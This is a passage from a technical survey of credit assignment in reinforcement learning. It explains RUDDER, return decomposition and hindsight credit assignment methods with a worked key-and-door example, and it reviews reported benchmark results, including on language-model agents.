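The example meets this condition. After the agent chooses, the rewards on the walk average zero. At the door, the average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 with the key and 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 without it. The only reward whose average depends on the choice is the one the agent receives when it chooses. The agent can therefore learn an action's value by averaging the immediate rewards for that action, without bootstrapping or traces. The advantages are still +4 and −4, as in the original task.

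This simple way of learning depends on the redistribution being optimal. Suppose the predictor responds to the key one step late, so the +4 or −4 arrives at step 2. The totals are still right, but an agent that only averages immediate rewards will never learn to take the key. A TD learner would, and it would have to carry the reward back only one step. For such cases, Arjona-Medina and colleagues offer variants that estimate the remaining future reward or use eligibility traces. They also note that proving the whole system converges to an optimal policy is difficult, because learning can settle at a stable point that does not correspond to an optimal policy.

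The ideal redistribution also changes with the policy. When the agent takes the key in 90 per cent of episodes, the average return is 12.2, so taking the key should get +0.8 and leaving it should get −7.2. A predictor that still starts at 9 gives +4 and −4 instead. This does no harm here because the gap between the two choices is still 8. In tasks with later decisions, an outdated predictor can give an early action the wrong credit, because the action's value depends on what the agent now does afterwards.

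### What the predictor has to learn

A predictor can be accurate and still place the reward on the wrong step. At the door, the agent's state shows whether it has the key. A network given this state can predict the return just as well from the key at step 10, without using the choice at step 1. Its prediction then jumps at step 10, and the reward is as late as before. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem explaining away, because later states explain the return and the action that caused it gets no credit.

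They address this by giving the network the change from each step to the next. "Has the key" changes only once, at step 1, so to predict the return at the end, the network has to store that event when it happens. In their Atari experiments, they also penalised prediction errors at every step, which trains the network to raise its prediction as early as possible.

RUDDER predicts the return with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries a memory from step to step. Successive predictions rely on the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar and cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. A network without memory estimates the return afresh from each state, so it makes a slightly different error each time, and every change in the error becomes a false reward.

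The predictor can also filter out luck. With 800 apple steps, the key's effect on the return has a standard error of about 6.5 after 20 episodes, because the number of apples varies so much. A network that treats all apples alike can quickly learn that each one adds 1 to the return. Once it accounts for the apples, only the luck at the door remains, and the standard error drops to about 1.3, however long the walk is. If the network had to learn an apple's value separately at each of the 800 steps, 20 episodes would be far too few.

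The LSTM resembles a value function because it predicts the return from the steps so far. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that they first tried to use an LSTM as a value function and failed. In one test task, the network's early predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as value estimates when RUDDER had already solved it. Their explanation is that the LSTM starts learning from the end of the episode, where less randomness remains. Errors there train its memory to store the important early event. The prediction then changes when that event occurs, and the change can be useful even while the predictions before and after it are far off.

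### How well RUDDER worked

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed a task called The Choice, which resembles the key-and-door example. The agent makes one choice at the start and then moves at random. Its return depends on the random moves and on a bonus for the better choice, and it receives everything at the end. The table gives the average number of episodes, over 100 trials, that each method needed before the agent reliably made the better choice. (The paper's caption calls the task a grid world, but the table belongs to its account of The Choice.)

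| Method | Delay of 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 35 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 3,520 | 3,814 | 3,667 | 3,850 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,921 | 22,911 | 41,922 | 50,464 |
| Q-learning with traces | 66,141 | 171,572 | 305,894 | 383,422 |

Q-learning is a form of TD learning that estimates the value of each action. At a delay of 35 steps, it needed about 100 times as many episodes as RUDDER, and Monte Carlo learning needed 13 times as many. RUDDER's learning time hardly changed with the delay, as we would expect if its predictor had learned to account for the random moves.

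In the figures, RUDDER's advantage over Q-learning grows more slowly with the delay than the exponential rate the paper describes. As the delay increases 3.5-fold, Q-learning's time rises 5.8-fold and Monte Carlo's 4.6-fold, somewhat faster than the delay itself. Monte Carlo's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation at 35 steps of about 60,000 episodes, more than the mean.

In the Trace-Back task, the agent must move up and then right, which gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end. Any other opening gives 50 immediately and nothing later. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,100 episodes and Q-learning with traces about 187,000. The best version of potential-based reward shaping, which adds bonuses to the original reward, needed about 36,000. Arjona-Medina and colleagues left out Monte Carlo learning because it does not transfer information back, but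 they note that it can solve this task very fast. The results therefore show that RUDDER carries information back faster than TD methods, but they do not show that it is the best choice for such a task.

The Atari results are less one-sided. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 games, training each for 200 million frames with three random seeds. RUDDER had the higher average score during training in 32 games and the higher final score in 29, which is close to the 26 expected by chance.

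RUDDER did much better in the four games that the paper singles out for their delayed rewards. The final score rose from 56 to 192 in Bowling, from 616 to 1,827 in Solaris, from 820 to 1,350 in Venture, and from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest. The predictor rewarded the agent for surfacing to refill its oxygen in Seaquest, a submarine game, and for moving towards the treasure in Venture.

In other games, RUDDER lowered the final score, from 102,916 to 23,367 in Gopher and from 32,383 to 15,068 in Hero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues trace most failures to the LSTM. They found false rewards in Hero, explaining away in Double Dunk, and a predictor in Qbert that had overfitted to the first levels. These failures occurred despite a safeguard that reduced the weight of the redistributed rewards when the predictor was inaccurate and ignored them when its error was large. They also warn that LSTMs have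 trouble with very long sequences, and that training one may not be worth the time if the reward isn't delayed. For Atari, they limited the predictor to stretches of about 500 frames.

### Rewards that must add up to the return

RUDDER credits a step with the change it makes to a forecast. Other methods look for a fixed reward for each state and action, r̂(s, a), such that the rewards in an episode add up to its return. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, describe the basic version, which Efroni, Merlis and Mannor had studied. A network learns to minimise the average of

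(G − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))²

over the stored episodes, where G is an episode's return.

This problem has many solutions in the key-and-door example, because an agent that takes the key holds it for the rest of the episode. The network can assign the key's average value of 8 points entirely to picking it up, split it evenly across the eight steps of walking with it, or assign it entirely to reaching the door with it. These solutions predict the returns equally well, but only a reward for picking up the key removes the delay. Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because the data contain far fewer returns than steps, and they warn that some solutions fit the returns but give the policy little guidance.

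Putting the 8 points on the door recovers the task's original rewards, averaged over luck. In theory, if the return is a sum of hidden step rewards, the learned rewards should approach those hidden rewards as the data grow. But in the key-and-door example, the hidden rewards are themselves delayed. Perfectly recovering them would give an agent the value of each apple, but the agent would still have to connect the door at step 10 with the choice at step 1.

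The usual benchmark for these methods doesn't test whether they can credit an action whose effect comes hundreds of steps later. It uses simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where a robot normally receives a reward at every step, largely for moving forward. The experimenters withhold these rewards for up to 1,000 steps and then give the robot the total. A method can solve this problem completely by recovering the hidden rewards, because each one belongs to the step that earned it.

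The simplest rule divides the return evenly among the steps. IRCR, which Gangwani, Zhou and Peng proposed in 2020, gives each state and action the average return of all stored episodes that contain it. In the key-and-door example, dividing these averages by the ten steps gives a reward of 1.3 for taking the key and 0.5 for leaving it. Every later step with the key also gets about 0.8 more than the same step without it. The total difference of 8 is correct, but only a tenth of it goes to the choice of whether to take the key, as with Minsky's equal shares.

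IRCR's averaging over episodes removes much of the luck, but it also shrinks the real differences between steps, so that an apple adds 0.1 instead of 1. The new rewards no longer add up to each episode's return, so IRCR lacks RUDDER's guarantee that every episode keeps its total. For example, if the agent has the key and finds all eight apples, the new rewards total 13.4, but such episodes return 17 on average.

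Ren and colleagues' own method, randomized return decomposition (RRD), lies between the even split and the least-squares fit. Adding up the predicted rewards for 1,000 steps at every update takes a lot of computation, so RRD samples K steps at random, adds up their predicted rewards and multiplies the sum by T/K, where T is the length of the episode. It then trains this estimate to match the return. RRD is the ordinary least-squares method when K = T and gives the even split when K = 1.

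In between, sampling penalises uneven rewards. Suppose K is 5 in the key-and-door example, and the network puts all 8 points on taking the key. Half of the samples include that step and give an estimate of 16 for the key's contribution, and the other half give 0, which adds a variance of 64 to the error. If the network spreads the 8 points evenly over ten steps, every sample gives exactly 8. RRD therefore favours smooth rewards, which suit a running robot better than a task with one decisive step.

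On the MuJoCo tasks, RRD with K = 64 generally learned faster than RUDDER and IRCR and ended with better policies. Removing the penalty, which favors smooth rewards, worsened results in most tasks. Ren and colleagues attribute RUDDER's weaker results to the difficulty of predicting returns far ahead and to its need for fresh episodes from the current policy, whereas RRD can reuse old ones.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) loosens the requirement that the scores for single steps add up to the return. Its method, Diaster, cuts an episode in two at a random point and trains a network with memory so that its scores for the two pieces sum to the return. The score for a piece can be any function of the events in it. The credit for step t is the score for the episode up to and including that step, minus the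 score for the same stretch without it. A second network averages these differences over the histories that lead to the same state and action. When Lin and colleagues removed this averaging, performance fell in all four tasks they tried, because the reward for an action then depended on events that the current state did not show.

Diaster beat RUDDER in all seven MuJoCo tasks tested and learned faster than RRD and IRCR in most, though it was slightly behind both at making a humanoid robot stand up. Lin and colleagues also varied the number of cuts. The method did poorly with no cuts, when the network predicts the whole return and isn't trained to divide it sensibly, and with a cut after every step, when it becomes the ordinary sum over steps. One or five cuts worked best.

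Two further variants change what the predictor learns from. Align-RUDDER, by Patil and colleagues (2020), aligns a few expert demonstrations with one another, which reduces the number of episodes the agent needs. But if every expert takes the key, the demonstrations don't show what happens without it. A causal version of reward redistribution filters out features of the state that don't affect the reward, such as the colour of the floor. It still assumes that the return is a sum over steps.

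### When two actions are both needed

The sum assumption suits quantities that accumulate step by step, such as distances, costs and numbers of products. It fails when actions matter only in combination. Suppose a task gives a reward of 10 only if the agent takes a key at step 1 and lights a lamp at step 2. The agent does each with probability 1/2, and the state at step 2 doesn't show whether it has the key.

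The best additive fit gives each action 5 points and subtracts 2.5 from every episode. It predicts 7.5 when the agent does both, 2.5 when it does only one, and −2.5 when it does neither. The true returns are 10, 0 and 0. The agent earns 5 points for lighting the lamp even when it left the key behind and the lamp was useless. Because the totals no longer match the returns, the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Diaster has the same problem whenever its cut falls between the two actions.

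If the state at step 2 does show the key, giving 10 for lighting the lamp with the key in hand and 0 for everything else makes the per-step rewards sum exactly to the return. But taking the key then earns nothing, so a TD learner still has to propagate the credit back to it. In general, if the last state records everything that affects the return, assigning the entire return to the last step makes the sum exact without moving any reward earlier.

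Differences between predictions handle the combination better. The prediction starts at 2.5, rises to 5 when the agent takes the key, and rises to 10 when it lights the lamp. If the agent leaves the key, the prediction falls to 0 and the lamp changes nothing. The credits always add up correctly but depend on the order of events, so in a successful episode the key gets 2.5 and the lamp gets 5, although both were equally necessary. RUDDER's derivation assumes that the return splits into separate contributions from pairs of successive steps, but in practice the LSTM can store whether the agent took the key and raise its prediction for the lamp only when the agent has the key.

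Reasoning by language models often has this structure, because one false step can ruin an otherwise correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten steps, each correct with probability 0.9, and succeeds only if all ten are correct. Its probability of success is 0.35. The best additive fit predicts 0.74 for a flawless answer and 0.35 for an answer with one fatal mistake. A perfect running prediction starts at 0.35, rises with each correct step and drops to zero at the first mistake. If that mistake comes at step 4, step 4 gets a credit of −0.48 and the later steps get zero.

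This matches the ideal token credit in *OPPO*, but training a predictor on outcomes alone is hard. A network that scores only finished answers can rely on their last line, which is another case of explaining away. Requiring a prediction after every step helps, but the network must still infer which steps were faulty from whether the final answers were right. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that success at this depends on how closely the outcome follows the correctness of the steps.

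### Letting a language model name the factors

All these methods start from the raw state, which may contain hundreds of numbers unrelated to the reward. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to narrow them down. Its method, LaRe, gives GPT-4o a description of the task and of what each number in the state means. GPT-4o then writes a short program that computes a handful of named factors from the state and action, such as a robot's height or the effort it uses. A small network, the decoder, turns these factors into a reward for each step. It learns by the least-squares method to make the rewards in an episode add up to the episode's return.

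GPT-4o writes several candidate programs and then combines them into an improved one. The algorithm runs the result on sample states and sends any error messages back to GPT-4o until the program works. All of the programs ran with this check, compared with 0 to 40 per cent without it, depending on the task.

For a humanoid robot learning to stand up, GPT-4o's programs reduced the 376 numbers in the state to between five and six factors on average. The factors had an average correlation of 0.49 with the true step rewards, compared with 0.20 for the raw numbers. In a predator-and-prey game, the factors had a correlation of only 0.12, though the raw numbers had almost none.

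LaRe learned faster than least squares, IRCR, RRD and Diaster on four MuJoCo tasks. On some tasks, it matched or beat an agent that received the true reward at every step. Qu and colleagues attribute this to factors that the true reward leaves out, such as the robot's stability. If so, part of LaRe's advantage comes from GPT-4o's knowledge of what makes a good robot rather than from better credit assignment. A version that dropped the decoder and just added or subtracted the factors still beat an agent that learned from the final return alone, which also suggests that the factors carry much of the information.

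The wording of a factor can determine which steps get the credit. In the key-and-door example, a factor for "picks up the key at this step" lets the decoder put all 8 points on the step where the agent picks up the key. If the program outputs only "is holding the key", the decoder gives the same reward at every step where that is true, which spreads the 8 points over the rest of the episode. Both programs describe the key correctly, and both allow the rewards to add up to the average return.

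Qu and colleagues prove that having fewer distinct factor values tightens the bound on the error in the learned rewards, but the proof assumes that the factors determine the true reward. If the program leaves out the key, the decoder cannot recover it. The method also needs states whose numbers have known meanings, and Qu and colleagues leave tasks with only image observations to future work.

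## Hindsight credit assignment: credit as what the outcome reveals about the action

Return decomposition measures an action by how much it changes a forecast of the return. Hindsight credit assignment works backwards from the outcome. Suppose the agent has received the reward at the door. If this makes it more likely that the agent took the key than its policy alone would suggest, taking the key deserves some credit for the reward. The agent is equally likely to find an apple on the way with or without the key, so finding one doesn't change the probability that it took the key, and taking the key deserves no credit for the apple.

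*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a family of learning rules. The rules are based on the hindsight distribution h(a | s, outcome), the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given its policy and a later outcome. The outcome can be a later state or the whole return, and each choice leads to a different formula.

### Two formulas from Bayes' rule

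Take a later state first. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the rewards of all later states, each weighted by the probability of reaching that state after the action. Bayes' rule rewrites that probability:

P(sₜ₊ₖ | s, a) = P(sₜ₊ₖ | s) · h(a | s, sₜ₊ₖ) / π(a|s)

Substituting this into the definition of the action's value gives the state-conditional form:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σₖ γᵏ · (h(a | s, sₜ₊ₖ) / π(a|s)) · rₜ₊ₖ ]

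Here r(s, a) is the average immediate reward, and the sum runs over all later steps. This sum is averaged over every episode that passes through s, including those in which the agent chose an action other than a. One episode can therefore update the values of all the actions available in s. The advantage is obtained by subtracting 1 from each ratio and subtracting the policy's average immediate reward from r(s, a), so any reward with a ratio of 1 drops out.

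For the return-conditional form, let h(a | s, G) be the probability that the agent took action a, given the return G. The same use of Bayes' rule, in the other direction, gives

A(s, a) = E[ (1 − π(a|s) / h(a | s, G)) · G ]

This average covers only the episodes in which the agent took action a. The formula needs no value function because π/h times the return serves as the baseline.

Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that h may be easier to learn than values or a model of the environment. Training it is an ordinary classification problem in which the action is predicted from a state and an outcome. There are usually far fewer actions than states, and an outcome often has only a few plausible causes.

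### The key-and-door example in hindsight

Suppose the later states show only whether an apple appeared or the door paid. The door pays in half of all episodes, and in 90 per cent of those the agent has the key. So h is 0.9 for taking the key, and the ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. For leaving it, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Apples have a ratio of 1 for both choices and contribute 4 points on average. The values are

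- with the key: 4 + 0.5 × 10 × 1.8 = 13
- without it: 4 + 0.5 × 10 × 0.2 = 5

These match the true values. The credit in a single episode is also more sensible than an ordinary return. In the misleading episode, the agent leaves the key, finds six apples and gets the reward at the door. That reward adds (1.8 − 1) × 10 = +8 to the credit for taking the key and −8 to the credit for leaving it, even though the agent left it. If the door gives no reward, both choices get zero, so the averages are +4 and −4.

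The return-conditional form reaches the same average by a rougher route. The walk gives at most 8 points, so a return of 10 or more means that the door paid. With the key, the return averages 14 when the door pays and 4 when it doesn't:

- door pays: 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 / 0.9) × 14 = 5.6
- door pays nothing: 0.1 × (1 − 0.5 / 0.1) × 4 = −1.6

The sum is +4. But in the misleading episode, leaving the key gets (1 − 0.5 / 0.1) × 16 = −64, sixteen times its true advantage. Even with a perfect h, the variance due to luck is 48 when the agent takes the key and 304 when it doesn't, compared with 11 for the plain return.

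The return-conditional form also requires h(a | s, G) to be above zero for every return the policy can produce, a condition the state-conditional form avoids. Suppose the door always gives a reward with the key and never without it. Leaving the key then has zero probability given a return of 14. The true advantages are +5 for taking the key and −5 for leaving it, but the formula gives +7 and +2. The state-conditional form still gives the correct values of 14 and 4, since it requires only that the policy sometimes takes each action.

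### Three small tasks

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both forms on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs for each. They learned h alongside the policy and compared the results with a standard policy-gradient method.

In the first task, Shortcut, the agent moves along a chain and loses a point at every step. One action leads to the next state and the other jumps straight to the goal. The state-conditional form learned to use the shortcut sooner than the standard method did. When the policy rarely took the shortcut, the standard method had little data to estimate its advantage, whereas the hindsight method could use episodes where the agent took the longer route.

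Delayed Effect is closer to the key-and-door example. The first action decides whether the last state brings a reward or a penalty, and the states in between look the same either way. Monte Carlo learning solved the task but did worse as the experimenters added noise to the intermediate rewards. The state-conditional form performed best under this noise. The return-conditional form did about as well as the standard method, because it had to estimate how much of each return was noise. It would have the same problem in the key-and-door example with 800 apple steps, where the total apple reward has a standard deviation of 14, which is larger than the door's reward of 10.

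The state-conditional form also learned Delayed Effect when the agent bootstrapped from the middle of the chain, where the state contains no trace of the first action. Harutyunyan and colleagues explain in an appendix that a perfect h would provide no useful information there. The method worked because h adapted faster than the policy, and this happened to push the policy in the right direction.

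The third task has no delay. Each of two actions usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other action's state, and the two states give noisy, overlapping rewards. Both forms beat the standard method when the agent could see which state it had reached, but only the return-conditional form did so when the agent could not.

### When later states give the action away

The state-conditional form suits Delayed Effect because the middle states hide the first action, but in most tasks later states reveal it. An agent that carries a key can usually see it, so every later state shows whether the agent took the key at step 1. In an episode with the key, h is 1 for taking it and the ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2. In an episode without the key, the ratio for taking it is 0. The formula therefore multiplies every apple's reward by 2 or 0, as if the key had produced the apples or prevented them. These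 errors cancel over many episodes, but the apples again add noise to the estimate.

*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) proved that this is a general problem. If each sequence of actions leads to a different state, a slightly simplified version of the state-conditional form is identical to REINFORCE. The paper adds that a milder version of the problem is common, because an agent needs detailed states to act well. Almost any action changes some detail of a later state, so the action seems to have contributed to reaching that exact state.

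Their alternative, counterfactual contribution analysis or COCOA, replaces the later state with a description of the rewarding outcome. The credit for a reward is that reward multiplied by

w(s, a, u) = h(a | s, u) / π(a|s) − 1

where u can be the size of the reward or a learned code for the object that gave it. The estimate is unbiased with a perfect h, provided that u contains everything needed to predict the reward. In the key-and-door example, u would be "an apple" or "a payment of 10 from the door", which restores the ratios of 1 and 1.8 even if the agent can see the key.

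The difference is large when the walk is long. The table gives the variance of the push on the choice at step 1, for a policy with one adjustable log-odds and a perfect h. The average push towards taking the key is 2 in every row.

| Method | 8 apple steps | 800 apple steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight from states that show the key (same as REINFORCE) | 23 | about 41,000 |
| REINFORCE after subtracting the average return | 2.75 | 52 |
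| Hindsight from rewards | 4 | 4 |
| Hindsight from rewards after subtracting their averages | 0 | 0 |

On the short walk, an ordinary baseline works better than perfect hindsight without a baseline. The last row combines the two by subtracting the door's average reward of 5, which leaves +5 or −5. The key's credit is then (1.8 − 1) × 5 = +4 when the door gives a reward and (0.2 − 1) × (−5) = +4 when it doesn't, so every episode gives the key the correct credit.

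Meulemans and colleagues proved a matching result for tasks with one decision at the start and one reward at the end. Variance is lowest when conditioning on the reward alone. Including more information about the state can leave the variance unchanged or raise it, at most to that of REINFORCE. They also tested this outside the simplified case, in a randomly generated tree where they could vary how often different actions led to the same state. With no overlap, the state-conditional form was as noisy as REINFORCE, and it improved as the overlap grew.

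On a key-to-door task, COCOA kept performing well as the distance between the key and the door increased, while the state-conditional form and the other baselines got worse. The experimenters could calculate the exact policy gradient in their test tasks, so they could attribute COCOA's better results to lower bias and variance.

The size of the reward isn't always a good enough description. Suppose the door gives a reward of 1, the same as an apple, and h doesn't depend on when the reward arrived. An episode has an average of 4.9 rewards of 1 with the key and 4.1 without it. Every such reward gets a ratio of 4.9 / 4.5, or about 1.09, whether it came from an apple or the door. The key's average credit is still correct, but most of it comes from apples. A code that distinguishes the door from the apples fixes this. The choice of description therefore affects what the agent learns from, and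 a designer might use it to favour a particular concept.

COCOA applies hindsight only to later rewards. It still credits each immediate reward to the action the agent has just taken, which leaves noise in the learning signal. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a 50-step task in which this noise is a serious problem. Only the first action matters, and it decides whether the last reward is +0.02 or −0.02. Every step before the last gives −0.08 or +0.12 at random. Even with a perfect h, COCOA learned much more slowly than the paper's version, R-HCA, which applies the hindsight ratio to immediate rewards as well.

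In a one-step test with two actions, this change reduced the variance of the update from 5.99 to 0.11. Ramesh and colleagues proved that R-HCA is never noisier than COCOA in one-step tasks or in tasks with a reward only at the end. In other tasks, it can be noisier if the immediate reward tends to offset later ones. They also report that R-HCA keeps its advantage over COCOA when h is learned and noisy rewards separate an action from its effect. When useful feedback follows soon after the action, ordinary methods with a learned value function still work better.

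### Learning the hindsight distribution

A perfect h already contains the answer to the credit assignment problem. An agent that knows it has the key in 90 per cent of the episodes in which the door gives a reward has little left to learn. The usefulness of hindsight in practice therefore depends on whether h is easier to learn than the values.

Estimating h by counting alone is no better than averaging returns. Suppose the agent takes the key in ten of its first twenty episodes and estimates each h by counting in those same episodes. The counts cancel in the state-conditional formula, leaving exactly the average return with the key and the average return without it, including all the noise from the apples. With 800 apple steps, the apples' ratio is typically off by only 0.8 per cent, but over 400 apples that error shifts the estimated gap between the two choices by about 6 points. Hindsight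 helps only if the learned ratio stays very close to 1 for rewards that the action didn't affect.

Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem when they applied the state-conditional form to Atari games with neural networks. The straightforward version barely learned because the network for h trained too slowly, and until it had learned something, it credited rewards wrongly or not at all. Negative returns could also push the policy towards whichever action h rated least likely, until the policy chose only that action.

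Three changes helped. First, the network learned only a correction to the policy's own probabilities, so every ratio started near 1 and moved only when the later state provided some evidence. Second, the algorithm weighted one-step TD errors instead of raw rewards. This works like the subtraction in the last row of the table, and it stopped the collapse from negative returns. Third, limiting h to three times the policy's probability helped in some games. It prevented a collapse in Breakout, where the network had made confident but wrong predictions early in training.

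Alipov and colleagues compared their hindsight method with A2C, a standard algorithm that uses a learned value function, on 32 games with three runs each. It did better than A2C in 10 games, about the same in 8 and worse in 12. In the other 2 it never improved on random play. One of its successes was Carnival, a shooting gallery game. A2C used its bullets on easy targets, while the hindsight agent learned the precise shots needed to hit a partly hidden windmill.

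In many games, h could identify the agent's action only from states a few steps later. Beyond that, it stayed close to the policy and gave no credit. The effect was much like cutting off the return after a fixed number of steps, and in StarGunner an A2C agent with a five-step cut-off did just as well as hindsight. In BeamRider, hindsight beat all four cut-offs tested, and its useful range grew during training.

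Credit was also misplaced in BeamRider. Three steps before a shot hit its target, the network credited every action that kept the ship still. Those actions made the ship more likely to be in the same position when the shot hit, but they didn't cause the hit. The network couldn't distinguish the exploding target, which mattered, from the ship's position, which didn't. COCOA addresses this problem by describing only the reward.

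*Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, a master's thesis by Schubert (2022), helps separate the merits of the idea from the difficulty of learning h. With a perfect h, the state-conditional form clearly beat the standard method on every task he tried. With a learned h it performed poorly, because h depends on the policy and the policy kept changing. Extra training on episodes from a different policy could make the problem worse, while starting from the current policy's probabilities helped h adjust to the changes. Schubert also split the state into separate variables. Learning was much more efficient when the algorithm ignored variables that couldn't affect the outcome, but he had to specify which ones those were.

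### A steadier ratio, but a less accurate one

The return-conditional form divides by h, so when h is small, a slight error in it changes the credit greatly. Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023), in *HINDSIGHT-DICE*, found that PPO became highly unstable when they used this ratio to calculate advantages. Limiting the ratio to between 0 and 1 made training steadier but slow. Their method, H-DICE, avoids the division by training a network to estimate the ratio directly, with a technique borrowed from work on comparing two policies using stored data. The network minimises an error that is lowest when its output equals the ratio. A second network, which predicts the return, supplies a correction factor.

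Velu and colleagues tested H-DICE on grid worlds, a lunar lander and simulated robots, with all reward given at the end of the episode. H-DICE learned faster and reached higher returns than PPO in most of these tasks, and its lead grew with episode length. On two of the four robots, it did about as well as PPO. Each result is an average of only three runs.

It is less clear that better credit assignment explains these gains. Velu and colleagues print the ratios for one square of a grid world, where going left leads into a fire and going right leads to a diamond:

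| Action | Return | Direct ratio π/h | H-DICE ratio | Weight on the return in H-DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −100 | 0.006 | 0.139 | 0.861 |
| Left | 69 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.985 |
| Right | −100 | 4.019 | 0.139 | 0.861 |
| Right | 69 | 1.949 | 0.014 | 0.986 |

The last column is 1 minus the H-DICE ratio. After a return of −100, H-DICE assigns both actions equal blame, although the direct ratios are very different and only the left turn leads into the fire. With the default settings, its ratio can't exceed 1, so no action can get blame for a good return or credit for a bad one. In this square, the method comes close to weighting every action by the return, as REINFORCE does. The gains may therefore come more from stable updates than from accurate hindsight. Velu and colleagues also found that training the extra networks up to 50 times less often hardly affected performance, which suggests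 that the policy didn't need an up-to-date h.

They expect H-DICE to struggle when the return is always 0 or 1, because it then has too few different outcomes to learn from. Many language model tasks have this kind of reward.

### Hindsight that is independent of the action

An agent can also use hindsight to remove luck from the return. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a baseline that depends on later events as well as the current state. The baseline is meant to estimate what the return would have been in the same circumstances if the agent had acted differently.

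In the key-and-door example, this baseline can use the number of apples. If the agent finds n apples, its expected return before it chooses is n + 5. Subtracting this leaves the door's reward minus 5. The key's average credit is still +4, but the apples no longer add noise. Ideal pairwise weights, of the kind that Zheng and colleagues tried to learn, would also remove this noise.

The baseline must not include whether the door gave a reward. If it included both the apples and the door's reward, it could predict the return exactly, so the difference would always be zero and the key would get no credit. To avoid bias, the later information in the baseline has to be independent of the action, given the state in which the agent took it. Mesnard and colleagues train a network to summarise the rest of the episode, with a constraint that keeps information about the action out of the summary. Their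 method therefore uses events like the apples, which have a hindsight ratio of 1, whereas the formulas of Harutyunyan and colleagues assign credit using events with any other ratio.

### Hindsight credit for language model agents

For a language model that acts as an agent, h seems almost impossible to learn in the usual way. Each action is a piece of text, so there are far too many possible actions for an ordinary classifier. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the language model itself instead. Their method, HCAPO, works as follows:

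1. The agent attempts the same task several times, as in GRPO.
2. For each action, the algorithm adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures how probable the model now finds that action, averaged over its tokens.
3. It divides this score by the average score of all the actions in the same attempt and limits the result to a fixed range.
4. It multiplies the result by the return, normalises it across the group and adds it to the GRPO advantage. In successful attempts, it sets any negative hindsight credit to zero.

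The scoring needs no new text, so it takes only about 8 per cent of the training time.

Step 3 departs from the theory, in which the ratio compares an action's probability given success with its probability under the policy. Tan and colleagues replace the policy's probability with the average action score. In the key-and-door example, the agent takes the key with probability 0.5, or 0.9 given that the door yields the reward. Its nine later steps are forced, so they have probability 1 either way. The true ratios are 1.8 for the key and 1 for each later step. HCAPO's version would give 0.9 / 0.99 = 0.91 for the key and 1.01 for each later step, so the only decision that mattered would get the least credit. The method favours actions that the model rates as likely given the outcome, which need not be the actions that caused it.

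Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and on WebShop, where the agent must find and buy a product. They tested HCAPO against GRPO and GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Task and model | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO |
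|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 72.8 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 56.8 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |

HCAPO clearly beat GRPO, but in three of the four cases its lead over GiGPO was smaller than the variation between runs. Tan and colleagues also took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods. An optional step that spreads credit over neighbouring actions raised the larger model's ALFWorld score to 96.9.

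On questions that require a web search, HCAPO's reported average with the larger model is 48.3 per cent, against 47.2 for GiGPO. However, the seven scores listed for HCAPO average 47.3, almost the same as GiGPO's average.

Tan and colleagues also present changes in behaviour as evidence that HCAPO finds unnecessary actions. In WebShop, HCAPO's agents took about 5.8 steps per task, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. The share of "redundant" actions, which the paper defines as those with a hindsight score of 0.9 or lower, also fell during training. But the same model chooses and scores the actions, so this share could fall simply because the model becomes more certain of its choices.

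HCAPO is least informative about failures. If a failed attempt has a return of zero, every action in it gets a hindsight value of zero, because the method multiplies by the return. The values then don't distinguish a wrong tool call from the correct actions around it. Tan and colleagues also warn that small models may judge past actions poorly, and that a prompt containing the outcome differs from anything the agent sees while acting.

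*GraphHCA* (2026) treats estimating h as the main practical difficulty, because the original approach needs a separate model and HCAPO needs another pass through the language model. It proposes calculating h in closed form instead. *RELACE* (2026) also estimates the credit for a language agent's actions from their likelihood in retrospect.

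## Temporal value transport: credit sent where memory looks back

Hindsight methods need a model of how an outcome changes the odds of each earlier action. Temporal value transport (TVT) uses the agent's memory instead. An agent at the door may look up the moment when it took or left the key, because it needs that memory to predict the reward at the door. TVT treats the lookup as a sign that the remembered moment mattered, and adds reward to that moment.

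Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*.

### Memory and attention

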